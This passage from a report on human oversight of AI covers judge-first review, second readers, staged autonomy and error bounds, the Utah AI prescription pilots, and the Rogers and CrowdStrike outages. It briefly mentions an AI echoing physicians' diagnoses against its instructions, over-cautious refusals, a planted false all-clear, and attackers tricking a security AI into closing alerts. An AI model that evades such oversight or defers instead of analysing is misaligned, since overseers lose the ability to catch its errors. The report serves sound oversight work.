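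Telecom has little comparable evidence beyond the helpfulness ratings from Interop Tokyo. Tests of root-cause analysis usually score the AI alone. For example, in ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, AI agents examine saved records of faults in Kubernetes, software that manages applications across many machines, and have to name the components responsible. The score measures how well an agent finds causes, but not whether an engineer could tell when it has named the wrong component.

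Network changes are well suited to explanations that people can check. An AI that proposes moving traffic could report that one link has been 92% full since 14:05, that the alternative is 40% full, and that the change should bring both to about 65%. An engineer can confirm the first two figures before approving the change and the third within minutes afterwards. If the links end up at very different levels, the engineer knows the AI was wrong about the network and can reverse the change. If the AI says only that the move would "improve resilience", the engineer can agree or disagree but has no figures to check.

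## Judging first, training and other review procedures

Organisations can also change how reviewers work by asking for their opinion before showing them the AI's, training them to recognise the AI's mistakes, adding a second reviewer or limiting how many cases each person handles in an hour. These procedures all take time, so each is worthwhile only if it helps reviewers catch enough extra errors.

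### The reasoning behind judge-first review

In judge-first review, the reviewer records an opinion before seeing the AI's. For example, a radiologist would note that a shadow looks suspicious before learning that the AI had labelled it harmless. The label can't influence the radiologist's first judgment, and the disagreement is a reason to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought this idea into AI research as a form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. They argued that people rarely analyse each AI recommendation and its explanation, because this takes effort, and instead follow the AI according to their general view of how good it is.

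In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or after pressing a button.

On questions where the AI was wrong, participants without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the advice immediately did so 8% of the time, and those in the three forcing designs 27%. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all questions it made almost no difference (57% compared with 56%), which implies that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs did about five percentage points worse than those who saw the advice immediately.

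The 27% figure combines results from all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, of 373 people, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

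### Judging first while the AI gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging first helps people cope with a failing AI. Eighteen final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. A random half answered before seeing the AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the verdict before hearing the sound.

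The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its verdicts to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When an AI is always wrong on a yes-or-no task, people are right only when they reject its verdict, so participants accepted about 42% of the AI's verdicts in the last block.

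Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right and the other group 65%. The pattern of accuracy across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but with only 24 people in each, the 13-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points. This is good evidence against a large benefit from judging first in this setting, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

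The judge-first group's unaided accuracy held steady throughout, but their confidence in their unaided answers declined. When the AI became unreliable, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they were changing correct answers to agree with it.

This was a fairly reasonable response to what they had been told. Suppose a physician gets 75% of sounds right alone, believes the AI gets 96% right and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

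$$\frac{0.96\times0.25}{0.96\times0.25+0.04\times0.75}\approx 89\%$$

How often the physician and the AI disagreed was the better clue. This physician would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of sounds, but would disagree on 75% once the AI was always wrong. Few participants seem to have noticed such a change. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

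Judge-first review records both the doctor's opinion and the AI's, so software could easily count the disagreements. A hospital might then learn from the records that an AI is failing even if no individual doctor notices. This is a reason to combine judging first with monitoring by the organisation.

The experiment was a laboratory task without a patient to examine, and 46% of participants had no professional experience. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with an image from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't tell how much of the result came from that mismatch and how much from the AI's errors. A real system's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

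### Using AI before or after one's own diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two orders with an AI that worked well. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for joint diagnosis.

One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as medical databases and Google, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. Doctors scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

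| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Final answers, judging first | 82% |
| Final answers, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient's care.

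Judging first may have done no better partly because the AI often repeated the physician's answer, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of judge-first cases, compared with only 3% when it had not seen them. Repeating physicians' diagnoses reassures them without giving them a second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's answer, and newer models may be better at following instructions to analyse the case first.

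### Why the results differ

Neither trial found that judging first beat seeing the AI first. Their results differ mainly in whether using the AI helped at all, and the most obvious reason is the AI's accuracy. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in their AI's answers, and it outscored unaided physicians, so a physician who deferred to it usually gained. In Schlicker's later blocks, deferring was usually a mistake. Everett's physicians also received reasons and critiques that they could check against the case. Schlicker's participants had the recording, images of the sound and a few details about the patient, but the AI gave them only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal".

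Neither trial can show how judging first affects how well people resist occasional errors from an otherwise good AI, which is what most hospitals need to know. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence in *Who Goes First?*. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight judged first.

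Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds, revising about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with it. The dermatologists who answered before seeing an AI's rating also rarely changed their answers. Judging first made the following difference on findings where radiologists usually agree about the right answer.

| | AI at once | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
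| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, it would lower average accuracy by about 1.6 points. But if a mistake caused by wrong AI advice did ten times as much harm as other mistakes, judging first would slightly reduce total harm. These differences are too small to be reliable with 19 people, but a hospital could repeat the calculation with its own figures.

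Two other medical experiments are more favourable to judging first. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians diagnosed best when AI advice came after their own diagnosis, and worst with no AI. Physicians who judged first examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could hurt with hard ones. The paper's explanation is that senior experts resist an AI that contradicts their stated opinion because it threatens their professional identity. If so, letting doctors record their first opinion privately might help, since they would feel less need to defend it.

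The extra time needed to judge first may be modest in medicine. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. In Everett's trial, judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Whether radiologists review images once or twice when using AI can also affect how jurors see responsibility for a mistake, according to AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

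None of these experiments involved security analysts or network engineers. Judging first would probably add more work in a SOC, because much of the benefit of AI triage comes from not having to investigate each alert from scratch. It would be better suited to rare, high-stakes decisions, such as a change to a core router. An engineer could write down the expected cause of a fault before opening the AI's diagnosis, although even a minute's delay matters during an outage.

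### Training and practice on the AI's failures

Trials have not yet shown whether general AI training protects professionals from being swayed by wrong advice. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still swayed physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial of colour-coded warnings also recruited only trained physicians, as did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which enrolled 60. A useful trial would give the course to a randomly chosen half of the physicians, then test everyone on the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

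Twenty hours of training is half a working week, or 36 seconds per case for a doctor who reviews 2,000 AI-assisted cases in the following year. That is little time if the training has a lasting effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a simpler exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot. This was a pilot with students, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff.

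Practising on cases where the AI fails could teach an analyst more specific lessons than a general course, which may teach that AI makes mistakes. For example, the analyst could learn that the AI they use tends to mark malicious emails as safe when they come from a supplier's real account.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested training built around groups of cases that software had found in the data and described in plain language. On images of road scenes, people and the AI were each about 79% accurate alone, and people using the AI without training scored 77.2%. The training raised that score, but practice without the descriptions did not significantly help. Adding recommendations about when to use the AI did not improve accuracy further and increased the time per image from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds.

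The same training made no difference on exam questions, where the AI scored about 20 points higher than people. Participants scored around 75% with or without the training. The AI often expressed uncertainty in its written explanations, so participants may already have known when to be careful.

That study was not set in any of the three sectors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends, but does not test, three measures for hospitals: simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, judging first, and pausing when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition.

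Simulation exposes analysts to AI mistakes faster than experience does. If an AI is wrong about one alert in 100, an analyst has to review about 2,000 alerts to encounter 20 mistakes, and may not recognise them. A practice set of 40 alerts, half with wrong advice, also contains 20 mistakes and takes 40 minutes at a minute each. But it could teach the analyst to expect mistakes far too often. A SOC could reduce that risk by stating the AI's real error rate and following the practice set with a longer one in which errors are as rare as in daily work.

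### Adding a second reviewer

Breast screening programmes have long had two readers check each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how well a second reader corrects the first. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw the areas that either an AI or one of five other radiologists had marked, and made the final decision.

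The counts below are for individual breasts and combine AI and human first readers.

| First reading | Number | Second reader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Cleared 193 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | Raised 55 new false alarms |

The second readers raised the share of correct decisions from 75% to 83%, mostly by removing false alarms. They were less effective at catching missed cancers, finding 38% of them, and they dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found.

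Final accuracy was 81% when the AI read first and 85% when a radiologist did, because this AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, however, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Second readers may have examined the AI's marks more critically, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

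Telling second readers whether an AI or a human had made the first reading raised the correction rate, by the study's own measure, from 13.6% to 19.1%. A hospital can provide this information at almost no cost. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, labelling advice as AI or human made no significant difference. The label may have been more useful in Sossavi's study because the radiologists had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures.

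The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Even after adjusting for this, Sossavi and colleagues estimated that the AI-first arrangement would recall 208 women per 1,000, compared with about 37 in the German PRAIM study. The results are therefore better evidence of how second readers behave than of how a real programme would perform.

A full second reading roughly doubles the reviewers' time, and it catches fewer errors if both reviewers see the same AI advice. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors independently would together miss 9%, but a false all-clear from the AI that misleads the first may also mislead the second. Ideally, the second reviewer should judge the case before seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's.

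Sending a second person only the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree takes less work than sending every case. In the earlier example, the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's in 60 of the 200 cases, so this rule would add 30% more reviews instead of 100%. It would miss the ten cases that both the reviewer and the AI got wrong. An operator could apply the same rule to network changes, but neither telecom nor security has a comparable trial showing how many errors it would catch.

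### Limits on cases per hour

Reviewers with too many cases may check the AI less. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes considerable concern that time pressure and heavy workloads lead clinicians to rely too much on AI. The pathology experts gave the AI's estimates more weight under a ten-second countdown, but this result doesn't establish a safe number of cases per hour.

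Some researchers already use speed limits as a precaution. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors reviewed video from a swallowed camera at no more than ten frames a second. The AI had removed many redundant images, so reviewing the video faster could have made them miss something. All the doctors had the same limit, so the study can't show whether the limit prevented mistakes.

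AI can change how long people take to read a mammogram. In the PRAIM study, the median reading took 16 seconds when the AI had tagged the mammogram as normal, 30 seconds when it had given no tag, and 99 seconds when it issued an alert about a possible missed cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Much of this difference makes sense, because normal mammograms contain less to examine.

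If a screening programme required radiologists to spend at least 30 seconds on every mammogram the AI tagged as normal, half of those readings would take at least 14 seconds longer. The AI tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal, so the rule would add more than an hour of reading time per 1,000 women screened. Radiologists might use the extra time to search for missed cancers, or they might wait for it to pass. A trial could test which they do by tracking their eye movements and including cancers that the AI had tagged as normal.

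Limiting how many alerts an analyst reviews per hour could cause a SOC that already leaves alerts unread to miss more threats. Suppose an analyst reviews 60 alerts an hour, six of them real threats, and catches half of those. If a limit of 30 alerts an hour raised the catch rate to 70%, the analyst would see three threats and catch about two, one fewer than before. The limit would help only if the SOC hired more analysts or had a reliable way to choose which 30 alerts each analyst reviews.

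## Letting an AI system earn more autonomy step by step

Human review takes time, so organisations want to do less of it as evidence builds up that an AI system is reliable. They usually do this through staged autonomy, loosening review in steps and requiring the system to pass a test before each one.

### From test data to sampled review

A cautious organisation might use six stages. The standards in the last column are reasonable minimums rather than an industry norm.

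| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence it yields | What should count as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Judges past cases from the organisation's own records | Accuracy and confidence calibration on local cases | An error rate below a limit chosen beforehand, checked separately for the most dangerous cases |
| Silent running | Judges live cases without showing anyone its answers | Accuracy on current data, compared with unaided people | At least matching the reviewers, with experts settling disagreements |
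| Advising | Shows reviewers its recommendations | Whether reviewers follow right advice and reject wrong advice | People with the AI do no worse than people without it, including on dangerous cases |
| Acting after approval | Prepares actions for a person to approve | Mistakes in carrying out decisions, and how often people stop an action | Enough actions without a serious error, confirmed by an independent check |
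| Acting with later review | Acts alone, and a person reviews every action afterwards | Real consequences, and whether people can undo mistakes | An error rate still below the limit, and corrections that arrive before lasting harm |
| Acting with sampled review | Acts alone, and a person reviews a random sample | A continuing estimate of the error rate | No final pass; fuller review returns if errors exceed the limit |

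Suppose a security operations centre (SOC) wants an AI to isolate laptops. Local testing shows whether the AI works with the SOC's own software and users, which the supplier's test results can't show. But the SOC's records contain past analysts' mistakes, so if the AI flags an intrusion that everyone missed at the time, the test will count the alert as a false alarm.

During silent running, the analysts never see the AI's verdicts, so automation bias can't affect the comparison. Experts should examine the cases where the AI and the analysts disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, because both may be wrong. This stage can also reveal practical faults, such as logs that reach the AI too late, but it can't show how analysts will react to the AI's advice.

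A system could therefore pass silent running but fail the advising stage. The agent in Microsoft's phishing trial made no mistakes of its own on the test emails, but analysts missed far more threats when Bono planted a false all-clear.

Once the AI prepares actions itself, a correct verdict can still lead to a wrong action, such as isolating the wrong laptop because two have similar names. An analyst's approval is weak evidence that an action was right, since the analyst may have clicked in haste. The SOC needs someone else to investigate a random sample of the approved actions from scratch.

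Reviewing the AI system's actions afterward is the first stage at which nobody can stop a mistake before it happens. It suits isolating a laptop much better than changing network routing, which can be harder to reverse. Review has to come before the damage becomes permanent, so a daily review may be enough for some tasks but too late for others.

Progress should also be reversible. A new model version, scanner or type of action can invalidate the earlier evidence, and the system should then repeat the affected stages.

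### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI makes mistakes in a share $e$ of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of $n$ cases without a mistake is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $e$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no errors in 100 cases, the upper bound is about 3%, and with none in 500 it is about 0.6%. The true rate could be far lower. The bound means only that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors in that many cases.

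The number of clean cases an organisation needs depends on the error rate it can accept. Under the earlier decision rule, an AI could isolate laptops on its own if it was right more than 91.5% of the time, but it had to be right about 99% of the time to change a core router.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 8.5% (isolating a laptop) | About 35 |
| 1% (changing a core router) | 300 |
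| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

A SOC that isolates ten laptops a day could collect 35 cases in four days. A telecom operator that makes ten core-router changes a month would need two and a half years to collect 300 cases, so it can't rely on live experience alone.

Demanding a perfect record also holds back good systems. An AI with a true error rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of handling 300 cases without a mistake. An organisation could instead accept up to three mistakes in 775 cases, which also gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. The same AI would have a 93% chance of passing, but the organisation would have to review more than twice as many cases.

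Retesting makes it more likely that an AI system will pass by luck. A system with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 100-case test. If its supplier can run the test ten times on new cases without improving the system, the chance of at least one pass rises to 39%. The organisation should limit the number of attempts or judge the system on the combined results of all attempts.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they catch only a share $H$, the bound becomes $3/(nH)$. For reviewers who catch 70% of mistakes, the bound is 4.3% if they find none in 100 cases and 0.9% if they find none in 500.

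The cases must also resemble those the AI will handle later and be reasonably independent of one another. Five hundred alerts from a single malware outbreak provide little more evidence than a few would, because an AI that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is using staged autonomy for medical prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health lets adults get acne treatments through an app without an office visit. The AI chooses from a set of preapproved treatments based on photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can prescribe only creams and other topical products, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

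*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily until the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. If they still find none after 500, it falls to 0.6%, or six wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients. That rate is probably acceptable for mild acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

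But a clean record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, 100 patients would produce four disagreements on average, and the chance of none is under 2%. Four errors in 100 cases would give an upper bound of about 9% on the error rate. The pilot therefore needs a clear rule for separating errors from differences of medical opinion.

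In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already issued. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions are sent and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The plan's benchmarks include how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

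Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewing physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician supported the renewal in 97% of cases.

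The two figures imply that the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the questioned cases. Some of the first physicians' doubts may well have been unnecessary. But only questioned renewals got a second opinion, so this procedure could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also give a second physician a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions, though the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. The additional approvals would be in cases the AI used to refuse, so its record on earlier approvals is weak evidence about them.

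The planned second phase may also yield less evidence than the draft agreement suggests. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. If that means 100 of the next 1,000 patients, finding no errors would give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, instead of the 0.3% from checking all 1,000.

Utah's medical licensing board called for the renewal pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, saying it had learned of the programme only after it launched. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that each such agreement is a controlled test of safety, and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't settle what evidence should be required to end that phase.

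### Harms that the prescription reviews could miss

Reviewing physicians can find a mistake only if the information in front of them reveals it. For example, some topical acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy, but if a patient doesn't mention being pregnant, she may get a prescription that looks appropriate to both the AI and the physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered a similar problem with prescription renewals in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), where it weighed whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health record from a traditional in-person provider.

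Other harms appear only after the review. Someone whose skin reacts badly may stop the treatment and tell nobody, and acne that the AI treats too mildly may leave scars months later. The renewal agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes it learns of, so the number reported depends partly on how actively the company follows up with patients.

Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case would be only about 5%. The bound is also much looser for small groups. If 50 of the 500 patients had dark skin, on which inflammation can look different in a photograph, finding no errors among them would still leave an upper bound of about 6% on their error rate.

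Physicians may also approve a poor choice because they have already seen the AI's recommendation. Nolla could measure this by using judge-first review for a random sample of patients. It could also follow up with every patient in the first two stages after several weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to give de-identified patient data to state-vetted auditors, who could check the results independently.

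### What a Level 4 certificate attests

Telecom operators can have an outside body, TM Forum, confirm how autonomous a system is. TM Forum validates Level 4 autonomy for one scenario at a time and publishes criteria for judging whether the system or a person does each part of the work. One example is its questionnaire on managing faults in individual customers' services, which it lists among the standards for its project on trust in Level 4.

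A certificate therefore shows that a system does most of a particular job without people, but not how often it makes mistakes. Two operators could both hold Level 4 certificates for fault management even if one operator's system chose the wrong fix ten times as often as the other's.

The criteria also leave room for judgement, though TM Forum is improving the evaluation tool that it found too subjective, according to Fierce Network.

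Operators' results are more informative, but they mostly measure speed and labour. China Mobile says reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut repair times by 30% on average and maintenance staffing by more than 30%. Some operators estimate that a highly automated network could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without human involvement. That figure would be more useful alongside the share of those tickets that customers or engineers later reopened, since a system can close a ticket without fixing the fault.

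A system that takes small, frequent actions can build a record quickly. Fierce Network also reports that T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. If someone had checked every adjustment and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.01%. But that record would be very weak evidence that the same system could safely reconfigure a core router.

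### Five successful phases before the Rogers outage

In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers learned that a track record can be badly misleading when the next change is different. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecom regulator, describes what happened.

Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases over several weeks. It rated the first change high risk, but its risk algorithm took earlier successes into account, so the rating fell to medium for later changes and to low for the sixth phase. A low rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, seek higher levels of approval or give it extra scrutiny.

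At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, Rogers staff deleted a filter while tidying up the configuration of the distribution routers. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed to the core routers, which carried traffic for the whole network. Without it, the distribution routers sent far more than the core routers could process. Rogers had not set an overload limit on the core routers, and they began to fail within two minutes.

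More than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers' mobile and fixed networks shared a core, so mobile phones, home internet and business connections failed together, along with the Interac payment services that relied on Rogers. Many customers could not reach 9-1-1. The radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another operator. Public emergency alerts did not reach Rogers' mobile customers either.

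The outage also disabled the tools that engineers needed to end it. Their remote access to the routers depended on the failed core, and many staff could communicate only through Rogers' own services. The company had to send people to remote sites, along with SIM cards from other operators. Engineers did not initially have the routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the team first focused on reversing one that had not caused the outage. Service was back by 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the outage began.

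Five successes would have been little evidence even if all the phases had been alike. The 3/n approximation does not work for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance of failure. The sixth phase was also a different kind of change. Xona Partners criticise the low risk rating because it did not account for the known danger of changing how routers share routing information. The industry normally treats such changes as high risk and tests them in a laboratory.

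The algorithm also let a good record outweigh the size of the possible loss. Suppose an outage costs just one dollar for each of 12 million customers, and a laboratory test costs 10,000 dollars. The test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an outage by more than 0.08 percentage points. Five successful phases can't show that the remaining risk is anywhere near that small. A better algorithm would base a minimum level of review on the worst plausible damage and keep that minimum however many phases succeed.

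People deleted the filter, and the risk algorithm was a scoring rule, so no modern AI model caused the outage. But an operator could make the same mistake with an AI agent by reducing the checks on the agent's first routing change because a hundred of its antenna adjustments had succeeded.

### The field that CrowdStrike's earlier updates never used

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike relied on an unrepresentative record. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates describing new signs of attack. One of these updates crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

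CrowdStrike had tested this type of update in March, and four such updates between then and late April had worked as expected. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July update based on the March test, the earlier successes and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", the software that checked each update before release.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why none of these had revealed the fault. The definition for this type of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the first four updates, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so the software tried to read beyond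 the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

The validator did not catch the problem because it also expected 21 values. Its approval looked like an independent check but relied on the same mistaken assumption as the update.

The earlier updates all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so their success gave no evidence about the fault, and a thousand more like them would have given none either. An organisation can look for such gaps by listing the features that could change the result, such as device type, command or patient group, and counting the reviewed cases that include each one. For example, an AI that has correctly isolated 10,000 laptops but no servers has not yet earned the authority to isolate a server.

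The faulty update contained pattern-matching rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from Falcon's AI models. As at Rogers, the weakness was in how the company interpreted past successes.

### Digital twins, small releases and rollback

Instead of waiting years for 300 live changes to its core routers, an operator can rehearse them on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. The AI proposes a change, the twin applies it, and software checks whether traffic still flows and whether any equipment overloads. The operator can also test rare and dangerous situations without putting customers at risk.

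A clean record on a twin puts an upper bound on the AI's failure rate in the simulation, but not on the live network. If the twin of Rogers' network had held a few hundred routes instead of the full set, its core routers might have kept working after the filter was deleted. Xona Partners recommend that laboratory equipment and test scenarios accurately reflect the live network. An operator could test its twin by replaying past changes, including ones that caused outages, and comparing the simulated results with what happened.

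The twin also needs accurate, current records of the equipment. TM Forum's project on trust in Level 4 sets rules for the quality of the twin's data and models the connections between equipment from different suppliers. These connections matter because a change to one supplier's routers can overload another's, as happened at Rogers.

After a change passes in simulation, releasing it to a small group first limits the damage from whatever the simulation missed. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, but it did not do this for its frequent content updates. Since the failure, it has released those in stages too, starting with a small group and moving to larger ones, with a waiting period at each step to look for crashes and other problems.

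The formula for clean records also gives a sensible size for the first group. If a fault crashes one device in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one crash. The July fault affected so many devices that a far smaller group would have revealed it. The first group should also include different types of device, because 3,000 identical laptops won't reveal a fault that affects only servers.

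Small releases help less when the parts of a system depend on each other. An operator could try a change on one distribution router, but a flood of routing information from that router could still overload a core network that serves the whole country. Overload limits and separate core networks address this danger. Rogers has since added the limits and begun separating its mobile and fixed cores.

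Rollback returns a system to its previous state. An operator can configure a router to roll back automatically if the engineer loses contact with it before confirming a change. Rogers had not set this up, but Xona Partners say it is unclear whether automatic rollback would have helped with the distribution routers. If the team had made one change at a time, they would at least have known which one to reverse.

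Rollback also works only if the equipment can still receive the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. Rollback cannot restore a 9-1-1 call that failed during an outage, so an action that could cause such harm needs review beforehand, even if a system can reverse it quickly.

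### Why a security record ages faster

Attackers deliberately search for untested cases like the ones that Rogers and CrowdStrike hit by accident. Suppose an AI has closed 3,000 alerts without missing a threat, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of wrong closures. An attacker then finds a way to disguise stolen logins so that the AI always closes the alert. The AI will miss every attack of this kind, and other criminals may copy the method against every company that uses the same product. The 0.1% bound was correct for the earlier mix of alerts, which the attacker has now changed.

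If the AI closes the alert for an attack that succeeds and no one investigates, the SOC may count the closure as another correct decision, which makes the AI's record look better.

Utah's renewal pilot shows that deliberate misuse can reveal weaknesses that ordinary cases don't. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled drugs. Safety in typical use is less reassuring for a SOC, because the cases it fears most come from people trying to deceive the system.

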